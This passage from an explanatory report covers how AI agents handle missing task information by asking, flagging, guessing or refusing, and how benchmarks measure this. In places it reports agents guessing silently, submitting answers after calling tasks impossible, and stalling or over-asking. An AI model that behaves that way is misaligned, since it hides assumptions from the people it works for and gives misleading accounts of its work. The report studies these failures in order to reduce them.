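# Training AI Models to Route Missing Information to Named People Instead of Guessing or Refusing

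## What it means to send an unknown to a named person

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, that can use tools to search files, send messages and change records. People give agents whole tasks, such as fixing a bug, booking a trip or drafting a contract, but the instructions seldom include everything the task needs. A good human assistant would look up some of the missing information, settle trivial matters alone and take the rest to whichever colleague has the authority to decide. To do the same, a model must notice that something is missing, judge whether it matters, work out who can settle it, and write that person a question they can answer without having seen the task.

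In this report, a gap is a fact or decision that the model needs for its task but does not have (some papers call this a "blocker"). A gap is material if the missing fact or decision could change what the model should do or deliver. The requester is the person who gave the model the task, and the respondent is whoever receives a question. In many tests, another language model acts as a simulated respondent. The owner of a gap is the named person with the authority to settle it. A ticket is a tracked record of one question, with its owner, reason, deadline and status.

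Most research covers a single respondent, usually the requester, so the model only has to decide whether to ask and what to ask. Choosing among several people is a separate skill, because a model could write excellent questions and still send them all to the wrong people.

### A contract with five unknowns

Suppose a purchasing manager tells an agent to prepare next year's contract with a packaging supplier. The agent has a template, a staff directory, the shared folders and the web. It finds that it lacks five pieces of information as it works through the template.

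The supplier's registered address is not in the request, but it is in the public register of companies. The template comes with a blue or a grey letterhead, and either is acceptable. The finance lead sets the payment term, which is the number of days the company has to pay an invoice. The purchasing manager, who made the request, sets the delivery date. The last unknown is the liability cap, the most that one side would have to pay the other for breaking the contract. A sales representative remembers last year's figure and would share it, but the decision is up to counsel, the company's in-house lawyer.

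Four of these gaps are material, and the letterhead is not. The agent can fill in the address without help, but it needs a different person for each of the other three material gaps.

### Six possible responses

The agent can guess silently, typing in thirty days, a plausible date and a round number for the cap, and hand over a contract that looks finished. This is the easiest option at the time, but it causes problems later for someone else. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTHABIT*, give the example of a traveller without a car who books a room based on a travel plan, then discovers that the plan assumes driving. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, point out that silent guessing also leaves no log of the assumption to audit and no chance for a person to step in, while each later step builds on the guess.

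A silent guess is hard to tell from a gap that the agent never noticed, because the output is the same. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a paper on agents that research a question and write a long answer, records whether they ask, state an assumption and proceed, or show no sign of having recognised any ambiguity. The last category covers both silent guesses and unnoticed gaps, but an agent that misses gaps has to learn to look for them, while one that guesses silently has to learn to mention the gaps it finds.

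A model can raise an unknown without asking a question by flagging an assumption, which means stating its guess openly so that someone can correct it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who wants a business trip booked. The assistant replies with a short plan that includes a budget and a deadline, says it will assume non-stop flights, and invites corrections before it books anything. Another OpenAI rule, which *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces, recommends the same approach for small matters because trivial questions "may waste the user's time and cognitive bandwidth".

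A flag takes a few seconds to read, but it protects the work only if someone who can judge the assumption reads it before the action becomes irreversible. If the agent writes "I have assumed a cap of £250,000" at the top of the draft, the purchasing manager will see the note but has no authority to approve the cap, so the agent has been honest about its assumption with the wrong person.

Looking the answer up takes computing time and occasionally introduces an error from a stale source, but it doesn't take up anyone's time, so it is the right way to find the supplier's address. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposite mistakes with a passenger who wants a later flight. One agent asks the passenger for a ticket number that the booking system already holds. Another searches the system thoroughly but never asks what "later" means, and books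 the wrong flight. The paper's method settles doubts about the user's goal before consulting the tools, because what to look up can depend on what the user wants. If the packaging supplier trades through two companies, the agent needs to know which one the manager means before it can use the public register.

Asking the requester interrupts them and delays the work. In *HIL-BENCH*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) use "selective escalation" to mean recognising which gaps the agent cannot close by exploration or inference. They stress selectivity because an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand. A subtler risk, noted in OpenAI's rules, is that a user who must confirm every trivial step may start confirming everything out of habit, and the approvals then protect nobody. Timing also matters, because a question before the first draft holds up the work,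 whereas one after it gives the requester something to react to but may mean redoing part of the draft. Whether a question is worth asking depends on how likely a wrong guess is and how much harm it would do.

Sending a ticket to an owner takes even more time and effort. The agent has to find the owner, explain a task the owner has never seen, and keep track of the question while waiting hours or days for a reply. It also uses the time of someone who did not ask for the work.

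OpenAI's rules include sending an email among the side effects that an assistant should control. In one example, the assistant may advise a user who is having trouble with a colleague but must never message the colleague on its own initiative. An agent therefore also needs permission to write to counsel. The purchasing manager can give it, or the company can build it into the product by deciding in advance whom the agent may contact and about what. Without permission, the agent can still draft the ticket and let the requester send it.

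Finally, the agent can refuse, which leaves the task undone but is sometimes the right choice. In *PassiveQA* (2026), a question-answering system abstains when its store of knowledge does not cover the topic, or covers it but lacks a needed item that the user could not supply either. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests models that must answer from supplied information, treats refusal as the correct response to a list of defects in that information. Most of those defects would be good reasons to ask a question if someone were available to answer it. Refusal is a poor response when the agent can reach a person who has the answer, as it usually can in an office.

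A sensible agent uses several of these responses in one task. For the contract, it looks up the address, picks a letterhead without comment, asks the purchasing manager for the delivery date, and sends one ticket to the finance lead and another to counsel. Guessing the letterhead silently is fine because the choice doesn't affect anything anyone cares about.

### Missing, ambiguous and contradictory information

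The five unknowns are all blanks, the easiest kind of gap to see. Trinh and colleagues plant blanks and two other types of gap in programming and database tasks. Information is missing when a required value appears nowhere in the task, as when a request to count "quick pit stops" in racing data gives no threshold for "quick". A request is ambiguous when it has several valid readings that lead to different results, such as a filter for "countries in the Middle East", a region people define differently. Instructions are contradictory when no result can satisfy all of them, as in their example of a request for patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric.

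Software engineers made similar distinctions long before language models. In its guidance on writing software requirements, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE, 1998), a professional body, asks that a specification be complete, unambiguous and consistent. A missing value makes a specification incomplete, a phrase with two readings makes it ambiguous, and requiring all lights to be green in one place and blue in another makes it inconsistent.

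What the agent should ask depends on the type of gap. If the delivery date is missing, the agent asks for a date. If the manager wrote "by the end of the quarter" and the company's financial year starts in April with a short first quarter, the agent should ask whether the manager meant the calendar quarter or the financial one. This gap is easier to overlook than a blank because either reading gives a complete contract. If the template gives thirty days for payment and an email from the purchasing manager gives sixty, the agent needs to know which document prevails. The author of either document may just repeat what it says, so the question should go to someone with the authority to overrule both, here the finance lead.

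*RefusalBench* also includes false premises, where the request assumes something untrue. For example, an instruction to extend a contract that ended last spring would have a false premise. Filling in a value can't fix that request, so it is more useful to ask whether the requester wants a new contract.

### Facts, decisions and the people who hold them

Some unknowns are missing facts, such as the supplier's address, and others are decisions that no one has made yet, such as next year's liability cap. Even a more capable model with better tools could not find the cap, because counsel has not chosen it. Li and colleagues draw a related distinction between facts about the world, which an agent should verify with tools, and preferences, which only the user can state. However, their scheme includes only one user, so it does not address whose decision a given gap is.

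Last year's figure is a fact, if the sales representative remembers it correctly, but it is a fact about what counsel decided for a different contract. It would fit the blank, since it has the right units and a plausible size, but an agent that entered it would present a precedent as this year's decision without saying so.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian sort an agent's reasons for pausing by what its next action lacks. In a specification gap, a required input is missing. An agent told to "give Sarah a bonus" does not know which Sarah, how much or why, and should ask for exactly those items. In a verification gap, the agent cannot confirm the current state, such as whether an earlier step worked. It should run one limited check, then either continue or hand over to a person. In an authority gap, the agent may have every input but lack approval for a binding or high-impact step. It should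 prepare the action, state precisely what it will do, and wait for explicit consent. They want company policy to determine which steps need consent, because a model can misjudge what is sensitive and an attacker can persuade it to treat a risky step as routine.

The person who knows the answer is often not the person with the authority to decide, and an agent can go wrong by finding only one of them. Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, define spread-out knowledge and spread-out authority separately. Knowledge is spread out when no participant holds all of it and nobody announces who holds which fact. Authority is spread out when the agent cannot carry out an important action itself and has to get a participant who can to do it. They also record contacting the right participant separately from getting that participant to act,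 since an agent may do the first but not the second.

In their setting, having authority means controlling a software tool, so an agent that asks the wrong participant gets no result and can tell that something has gone wrong. With the contract, the agent gets no such signal, because it can type £250,000 into the liability clause without anyone's approval. Company rules determine who has authority over the contract, and a breach may be discovered only when a shipment goes wrong and the lawyers open the file.

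The sales representative's recollection is still evidence, and counsel may find it useful. The agent should include it in the ticket, labelled as a recollection, and leave the decision to counsel. Counsel may know little about packaging or how much the contract is worth, so the agent has to supply that information as well.

### What a ticket contains

The closest precedent for a ticket is a rule in IEEE's 1998 guidance, which treats a specification as incomplete if it contains the phrase "to be determined". When writers could not avoid the phrase, IEEE asked them to record why the answer was unknown, what had to happen to resolve it, who was responsible, and by when. A newer international standard superseded the IEEE document in 2011, but those four items are still a good basis for a ticket. An agent's ticket needs a few more, because the agent must also plan for getting no reply and for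 its own work while it waits.

Here is a complete ticket for the liability cap.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | What liability cap should clause 11 of next year's packaging contract contain? |
| Why it matters | The clause limits what either side must pay the other after a breach. The contract is worth about £400,000 and binds the company for a year. |
| What was checked | The template leaves the clause blank. The purchasing policy gives no figure. Last year's signed contract is not in the shared folders. A sales representative remembers £250,000 from last year; no document confirms this. |
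| Options | (a) £250,000, the remembered figure; (b) £400,000, the value of the contract; (c) another figure, or different wording for the clause. |
| Owner | Helen Marsh, company counsel |
| Deadline | Thursday, 12 noon. The purchasing manager wants to send the contract on Friday. |
| If nobody replies | The agent sends one reminder and tells the purchasing manager. Clause 11 stays blank and the contract does not go out. |
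| Work that continues meanwhile | The agent completes all clauses that do not depend on the cap and marks clause 11 as open in the draft. |

Counsel can answer this with a single letter, and the list of checks keeps them from suggesting places the agent has already looked. A busy reader may pick the first option just because it is there, so the ticket gives the source of each figure and leaves room for an answer the agent did not think of.

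The agent's plan for getting no reply depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. A signed liability clause is hard to undo, so the agent holds the contract back. With the ticket to the finance lead, the agent could reasonably put the template's thirty days into the draft as a flagged assumption if no reply comes by Thursday, since the finance lead still has to approve the term before anyone signs. Under OpenAI's rules, an agent that is unsure of the user's goals should similarly keep the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding low.

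The agent can ask the purchasing manager for the delivery date without any of this, because the manager assigned the task, knows the background, and can answer a one-line question in the same conversation.

When counsel replies, the agent enters the figure, records who decided it and when, and closes the ticket. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian ask for a similar record of every pause: the time, the action the agent held back, the condition it could not meet, the user's message at that point, what the agent did in response, and the result. Without this record, an observer can't tell whether an agent stopped to wait for counsel or crashed.

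## Theory: when a question is worth asking, and why models guess

Every ticket takes up someone's time, even if it turns out not to matter. Decision theory had a way to weigh that time against the harm of a wrong guess long before language models existed. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), the engineer Ronald Howard worked out how much a company should pay to learn an unknown, such as a rival's bid, before making a decision. In Howard's account, information is worth only as much as it improves that decision.

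### What an answer is worth

Suppose an agent must choose an action a without knowing some fact x, and the payoff U(a, x) depends on both. Without the answer, the agent can only pick the action with the best average payoff over the values x might take. With the answer, it can pick the best action for the actual value. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the difference between the two:

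EVPI = E[ max U(a, x) ] − max E[ U(a, x) ]

Here E is the average over the possible values of x, weighted by their probabilities, and max picks the best action. The agent chooses after learning x in the first term and before learning it in the second. The value is never negative, because the agent can ignore what it learns. It is zero if the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer, so the agent has no reason to ask about the colour of the letterhead.

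Suppose an agent's guess is right 70% of the time and a wrong guess loses 100 points. Guessing loses 30 points on average and knowing the answer loses none, so the answer is worth 30 points. The agent should never give up more than that to ask for it, even if the reply is certain to arrive and be correct.

People don't always reply. If the agent falls back on its guess when it hears nothing, a question is worth 30 multiplied by the chance of a useful reply. Suppose the penalty for asking is 10. Asking a colleague who has a 60% chance of replying usefully is worth 18, a net gain of 8. Asking a colleague who has a 20% chance is worth 6, a net loss of 4.

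The same calculation can rank the people a model might ask, and the person most likely to give a useful reply does not always rank first. A director who gives a useful reply 90% of the time, but whose time costs 20, scores 27 − 20 = 7, just below the first colleague's 8.

A reply also has to be more reliable than the guess it would replace. Suppose there are two possible answers, the agent's guess has a 70% chance of being right, and a wrong answer carries a loss of 100. If a respondent always replies but is right only 65% of the time, the guess is still more likely to be right even when the reply contradicts it (0.70 × 0.35 = 0.245, against 0.30 × 0.65 = 0.195). The agent keeps its guess either way, so the reply is worth nothing. A respondent who is right 90% of the time cuts the average loss from 30 to 10, which makes the reply worth 20.

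The ranking is wrong for the liability cap in the packaging contract, which is counsel's decision. If the sales representative replies 95% of the time and counsel 20%, the calculation puts the representative first, at 28.5 to 6, because it treats every reply as a report of a fact. Setting the representative's chance of a useful reply to zero corrects the order, but then a rule about authority determines the order. Counsel's 6 is also still too low to justify asking, so the agent would skip the ticket and enter its own guess, which it has no right to do.

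It works better to remove guessing from the agent's options. If the agent may not decide the cap itself, it has to hold the contract back until counsel answers. Suppose holding it back means a loss of 60. Counsel's answer is then worth 60, and even a 20% chance of getting it is worth 12, which is more than the loss from sending the ticket. Company rules determine who may answer, but this arithmetic still helps the agent decide whether to write and whether to send a reminder.

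### Estimating the value with a language model

An office agent has no table of probabilities and payoffs. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gets the probabilities from the language model. The model assigns a probability to each possible user intention. For each candidate question, it predicts how the user would answer under each intention, then revises its probabilities after each predicted answer. The agent asks the question with the highest expected improvement after subtracting a fixed penalty for asking, and acts once no question's expected improvement exceeds that penalty. The paper doesn't address authority, because its only user has both the answer and the right to give it.

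Dong and colleagues tested the value rule on guessing games, flight choices and online shopping. They compared it with asking a fixed number of questions and with asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. Without any tuning, the value rule matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Part of the advantage comes from accounting for stakes. Naming the right animal earned 1 point and the right disease 10, and the model asked about the disease for several rounds longer under the value rule than under a confidence threshold.

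The value rule did worse when the penalty for asking was higher. On the guessing games with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 5.01 at a penalty of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best rival. At a penalty of 0.10, it scored 1.38 against 2.28. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. The agent using the value rule evidently overestimated how much its questions would help.

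Many other methods choose the question that most reduces uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a question's expected information gain as the entropy of the user's goal before the question minus its average entropy after the answer, and uses an approximation of this gain as a training reward. Entropy measures uncertainty, here in bits. It doesn't account for how much a wrong guess would matter. If blue and grey letterheads are equally likely, learning the colour removes one bit, the most that a question with two possible answers can remove. If the agent is 90% sure that the payment term is thirty days and not sixty, learning the term removes less than half a bit. An agent that maximised information gain would therefore ask about the letterhead first, even though a wrong payment term would matter more.

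*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared the two measures in otherwise similar agents. The value-based agent keeps a handful of weighted hypotheses about what the user wants and simulates the user's answer to each possible question. It asks only if the expected improvement over acting at once outweighs the effort of reading and writing the messages. On ambiguous factual questions with GPT-5.4-mini, agents that considered only uncertainty were about as accurate but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. On cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, the value-based agent satisfied 56–59% of preferences when it had examples of other users to draw on. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The users in both tests were simulated.

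The calculation also applies when an agent acts on a flagged assumption. If the user can easily correct a wrong answer, acting is a way to get information too, so the agent can compare asking first with acting and being corrected. In a test with a small Llama model, the value-based agent needed less clarification in total once corrections were possible, while every other method used more. Longer reasoning did not replace the calculation. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of ordinary reasoning agents, the agents asked for fewer clarifications, apparently because they used the extra reasoning to improve their answers.

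Both of these value rules look only one question ahead, which can go wrong when gaps interact. Suppose a contract has two gaps, the agent's guess for each is independently right 70% of the time, and a wrong guess on either one makes the contract fail and loses 100. Guessing both loses 51 on average. Settling one gap cuts the average loss to 30, so a single answer is worth 21. If each question costs 22, an agent following a one-step rule asks nothing, even though settling both gaps is worth 51 and costs 44.

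*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) uses a rule that needs only a prompt. At each step, the agent scores its confidence in its next action and, separately, how incomplete the request seems. It asks a question whenever the incompleteness score reaches 0.5. Separate scores help because low confidence may only mean that the search is difficult, which the user can't help with. On household tasks where half the requests were left incomplete, this rule raised a combined score for asking at the right times by 73% over using a single confidence score, averaged across five models.

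However, the results were sensitive to the threshold. When Matsnev raised it from 0.5 to 0.75, the share of incomplete household requests that GPT-5.1 asked about fell from 48% to 4%, while DeepSeek-v3.2 got its best score at 0.75. Average task success also fell from 28.6% to 27.0%, seemingly because the agents spent effort debating whether the request was complete. A threshold on doubt doesn't account for the harm of an error or the burden of a question, so someone has to reset it for each model and task.

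### Asking only when the result could change

When a task follows an exact formula, a program can work out which questions matter. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) turns each test task into an optimisation problem, so that a solver can compute how much the agent could lose by leaving a fact unknown. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, applies a simpler idea to medical risk scores, where doctors' notes often leave out some of the inputs.

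The HEART score for chest pain, for example, adds up points from several findings. A total of 0–3 means low risk, 4–6 moderate and 7 or more high. Troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, contributes 0 to 2 points. If the troponin result is missing and the other findings add up to 2, the total could be anywhere from 2 to 4, meaning low or moderate risk, so the system asks for the result. If the other findings add up to 0, the patient is low-risk whatever the result, so the system doesn't ask.

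The language model's only job is to read the note and mark each input as present, absent or unknown. It must support each claim with an exact quotation. Ordinary code then computes the lowest and highest scores still possible. If these bounds allow more than one risk category, the code generates a question about an unknown input that could change the category, and recomputes the bounds after each answer.

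Vera Zúñiga compared this with two simpler policies on 1,200 synthetic emergency cases covering six medical scores. A simulated clinician answered the questions. The results below are for cases where each input had a 30% chance of being missing and the system read the notes perfectly.

| Policy | Correct category | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every missing value | 99.7% | 1.93 |
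| Ask by bounds | 99.7% | 1.14 |
| Treat missing values as normal | 89.9% | 0.28 |

The bounds method gave the same accuracy with 41% fewer questions. Treating missing values as normal avoided most of the remaining questions but got one case in ten wrong. When half the values were missing, the bounds method asked 34% fewer questions, because more of the missing values could affect the result. The accuracy of treating missing values as normal fell to 82.4%.

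In the main trial, Claude Haiku 4.5 read the notes, half of which were designed to leave the risk category open. Treating missing values as normal put 8.5% of patients in too low a category, compared with 0.1% for the bounds method. Claude Opus 5.5, handling the whole task as an agent, was as accurate as the bounds method, but 9.5% of its questions could not have changed the result.

In terms of Howard's theory, the code checks whether an answer could have any value. It needs no probabilities, so a model's overconfidence can't make it skip a necessary question, although the model can still misread the note. But the code also triggers a question when a different result is very unlikely, and it needs a formula, which exists for a contract's total but not for its liability cap. If company policy requires a director's signature on contracts above £500,000, and the missing quantities could only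 bring the total to between £380,000 and £420,000, the agent can decide who signs without asking about quantities.

In the main trial, grading by accuracy favored a less careful policy. When the simulated clinician sometimes didn't know or gave a wrong answer, treating missing values as normal had the highest accuracy of any method, 88.0% compared with 87.0% for the bounds method. But it placed 8.4% of patients too low, compared with 0.3% for the bounds method. The accuracy figure counted a refusal to commit as an error, which favored a policy that rarely asked and rarely hit an unanswerable question.

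### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models are flawed because they reward guessing. They give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess that is right with probability p scores p on average, while abstaining scores 0. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that under this kind of grading, abstaining is never a model's best response, whatever probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. Such grading also gives no credit for requesting clarification.

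Developers who tune models to do well on such tests will tend to produce models that guess. Kalai and colleagues argue this from incentives and do not measure how much guessing the grading causes. They trace the first errors to an earlier stage, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this stage. A delivery date that only a purchasing manager knows is a more extreme case, because it appears in no training text.

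They propose penalizing errors and stating the penalty in the test's instructions. The model is told to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer scores 1 point, an error loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" still scores 0. A guess with probability p of being right then scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 for 90%. With a penalty of 3, a model that is 70% sure would lose 0.2 points on average by guessing, so it should abstain.

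In a test with nobody to ask, the penalty can only turn guesses into refusals. If the test adds a respondent who gives a useful reply 60% of the time, and asking does not lower the score, the best policy becomes asking first. Under right-or-wrong grading, asking first and guessing if no reply comes scores 0.88, compared with 0.70 for guessing at once, so the question adds 0.18. With the penalty of 3, asking first and abstaining if no reply comes scores 0.60, compared with 0 for abstaining at once. The penalty more than triples the value of the question, just as a larger loss from an error would raise it in Howard's calculation. A test meant to encourage questions therefore needs someone to answer them, and a penalty strengthens the incentive to ask.

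The proof assumes that anyone can judge an answer from the prompt and response alone. Kalai and colleagues note that this excludes cases where a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobiles. A penalty also does little for a model that hasn't noticed the second meaning, because it will be confident and answer anyway.

### Handing over when confidence falls

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies a small model that can pass its task to a larger one partway through an answer. The small model keeps an estimate, B, of the probability that its finished answer will be right. As it writes, it updates B using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The evidence comes from signals such as how evenly the model's probabilities are spread over possible next words. A separate step learns from past tasks how well these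 signals predict success, because a model can give a high probability to every word it chooses and still be wrong.

Let L be the cost of a wrong answer, γ the cost of handing over, and q the chance that the larger model gets it right. At the end of the answer, keeping the task costs (1 − B)L on average and handing it over costs γ + (1 − q)L. Handing over is cheaper when

B < q − γ/L

If the larger model is right 90% of the time and handing over a question is 15% as bad as an error, the small model should hand over any question it is less than 75% confident of answering correctly.

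In this model the helper always responds, though sometimes wrongly. If the person may not respond and the agent keeps its guess in the meantime, the condition for asking becomes B < 1 − γ/(rL), where r is the chance of a useful reply. With an error penalty (L) of 100 and a question penalty (γ) of 10, the threshold is 83% for the colleague who replies 60% of the time and 50% for the one who replies 20% of the time. An agent that is 70% confident therefore writes only to the first, as before.

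The small model can also wait before handing over an unfinished answer, since a few more words may settle the doubt. In Shaikh's simulation, a policy that accounted for the benefit of waiting reached 96.0% accuracy and handed over 40% of tasks. A simpler rule that ignored this benefit reached 93.4% and handed over 68%. The model has more reason to ask early when the helper is a person, because a late question leaves them less time to reply.

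All of this depends on calibration, which means that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Shaikh proves that, at the break-even threshold, the extra loss from acting on a mistaken estimate of B is at most L times the average error in the estimate. In a simulation that made 30% of the failing cases look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The small model also handed over only 37% of tasks, down from 47%, even though it needed more help.

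Shaikh also tested a simplified version, with a fixed threshold, on two Qwen coding models and 257 programming tasks. The small model solved 62.3% alone. When it handed 37% of the tasks to the larger model midway, the pair solved 74.7% while generating about as much text as the small model did alone. But the larger model also failed on 43 of the 97 tasks that the small one couldn't solve, so help was least reliable on the tasks that needed it. Questions that are hard for an agent may well be hard for counsel too, and the formula doesn't account for this because it treats q as constant.

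Current models are often poorly calibrated. Matsnev found that GPT-5.1's stated confidence exceeded its success rate on every benchmark, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points depending on the benchmark and the prompt. In the earlier example, an agent that is right 70% of the time but estimates its accuracy at 95% values the answer at 5 instead of 30. It then values the first colleague's likely reply at 3, sends no question, and misses an expected gain of 8.

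### Costs, beliefs and replies in a real organisation

The formulas assume that the cost of an error and the cost of a question are known. Few companies could estimate the cost of a badly chosen liability clause. Dong and colleagues assign the same cost to every question and describe this as a first approximation. In an office, the tenth question of the morning is probably more disruptive than the first, and the disruption falls on the person who answers, while the requester gets the benefit. Rough figures may be good enough, though. With the other numbers unchanged, writing to the first colleague is worthwhile as long as an error costs more than about 56, so a company could sort its decisions into a few broad levels of harm.

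Calibrated beliefs are harder to supply. A company can compare an agent's stated confidence with how its past work turned out and correct for the difference. But this requires enough finished tasks with known outcomes, and a new kind of contract has none. Past outcomes also help only with gaps that the agent noticed. If an agent reads "end of the quarter" without considering that it could mean a quarter of the financial year, it has no uncertainty about the date to enter into the formula.

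A person's chance of replying isn't fixed either. It depends on their workload and on how easy the question is to answer, and it may fall as an agent sends more questions, so the agent needs records of how people actually respond. Even occasional failures can lower accuracy substantially. Vera Zúñiga's less reliable clinician could not answer 10% of questions and answered another 5% wrongly, which lowered the accuracy of every policy that asked questions by between 12 and 16 points, mostly because one "don't know" about the decisive input left the case open. An agent in a company can try the next person on its ranking when the missing item is a fact, but when it is a decision, the agent can only remind the owner, find out whether someone else may decide in their place, or hold the work back.

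## Tests in which one person holds the missing facts

An agent can only decide whether to ask for missing information if it notices that something is missing. To find out how often agents notice, researchers take tasks that models can already solve, remove some of the facts, and give the agent a way to ask for them. They then compare its results with results on the complete tasks. If an agent does well with all the facts but badly when some are removed, lack of skill is not the main problem.

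In some of these tests, a simulated respondent holds every missing fact and answers immediately. In others, nobody answers, and the researchers only record whether the agent asks, stops or carries on.

### Earlier clarification datasets

This kind of research began before agents existed. Rao and Daumé III (2018) trained a neural network to rank clarifying questions by Howard's expected value of perfect information. Two datasets followed in 2020, AmbigQA for ambiguous factual questions and ClariQ for clarifying questions in open-ended dialogue. QuestBench (2025) consists of logic and maths problems that lack a variable. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models that could solve the complete problems picked the right question only 40–50% of the time.

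Trinh and colleagues designed HiL-Bench, released in April 2026, to remove three limits they see in earlier work: the missing information is usually obvious from the request itself, a task seldom has more than one gap, and the scoring doesn't penalise a model that asks about everything.

### How HiL-Bench rules out lucky guesses

HiL-Bench has 300 tasks. In half of them the agent repairs real software, and in the other half it answers questions about a database by writing SQL queries. Human annotators planted three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in total. Of these, 42% are missing values, 36% ambiguous requests and 22% contradictions.

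A lucky guess would earn the same result as a good question, so the annotators had to choose gaps that an agent could not guess. Each gap needed one exact answer that was not in the agent's files and could not be worked out from the answers to other gaps. The annotators rejected gaps such as the number of times a program should retry a failed step, because an experienced developer would guess three. Trinh and colleagues then checked the tasks by running them. The reference models had to pass no more than 5% of the time when they had no way to ask, and at least one had to pass about 90% of the time when given every answer in advance.

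The respondent is a Llama model that compares each question with a list of the planted gaps. If the question targets one of them, the agent gets the exact answer. Otherwise it gets "irrelevant question". A question that covers several gaps gets at most one answer, and a very broad question gets none. The team checked these decisions against human labels and found that the Llama model had rejected about one in eleven valid questions, so the scores slightly understate how well agents ask.

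Most of the gaps become apparent only during the work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 raised 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database and the business notes, but only 11% when it could read only the request. So an agent can't complete these tasks by sending a list of questions at the start. The gaps in the packaging contract also become apparent during the work.

### Results with and without the facts

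Two measures describe how well an agent asks questions. Gap recall is the share of material gaps the agent asked about, and question precision is the share of its questions that addressed a material gap. HiL-Bench combines them into one score, Ask-F1. In the table below, an agent passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Passed with all facts | Passed with ask tool | Gap recall | Question precision |
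|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| **Software tasks** | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
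| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

Every model lost more than half of its passes on the database tasks and nearly all of them on the software tasks. But the pass rate is a harsh measure, because one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. An agent with an independent 61% chance of raising each of four gaps would raise all four in only 14% of its attempts. Gap recall measures more directly what the models overlooked. Even the best of them missed 39% of the gaps in the database tasks and 64% in the software tasks.

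Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have more trouble detecting missing requirements in software tasks because they have learned so much about common programming practice. A model that lacks a requirement fills in the usual choice without detecting that it has made one. Database questions more often depend on an organisation's own definitions, for which there is no usual choice.

### How the models failed

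The same team had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed runs by cause. The GPT models tended to form a wrong belief early and act on it confidently. In one run, according to the business notes, the column "economic_resilience" did not exist in the production database. GPT-5.4 took "stable economic conditions" to mean that column anyway and queried it. These models asked only one or two questions per task, and having the ask tool barely changed how they failed.

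Claude Opus 4.6 explored for much longer than the others, using up to five times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). It sometimes wrote that a task was impossible and then submitted an answer anyway. On database tasks with the ask tool, this accounted for 40% of the failures in which the agent pursued the wrong objective or made something up, though the sample is small (eight of 20 runs). An agent that does this has noticed the problem but needs to learn to ask about it.

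Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most questions on database tasks, 6.6 on average, and many were too broad to get an answer. It often stalled before running a query when it didn't have the ask tool, but stalled less when it did. When its tool use failed with the ask tool available, it had usually made the right call with the wrong details.

In the extended results, which include some newer models, GPT-5.5 raised 55% of the gaps in the software tasks and passed 32% of the tasks, up from 27% and 1% for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 had an overall gap recall of 50%, compared with 49% for its predecessor. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures describe the first half of 2026. Gap recall doubled in one model family with a single release, which suggests that both the size of the problem and the way a family fails can change.

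### The type of gap and the software around the model

Trinh and colleagues conclude that each model family's way of failing comes from the model itself, because it persisted across both kinds of task. But they ran every model in the same harness, the software that controls what the model sees and carries out its tool calls, so they could not tell how much the harness contributed.

In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) combined five models with four harnesses and ran each pair on 48 tasks, such as setting permissions on a directory or counting the lines in a file. Each task had a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or a constraint was either ambiguous or missing. The goal is what the agent should deliver, the context is the inputs it should use, and the constraints are what it must not do. The table gives averages over all 20 model-harness pairs.

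| Version of the task | Finished the work | Kept to the constraints | Did both | Did both if questions had brought answers (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
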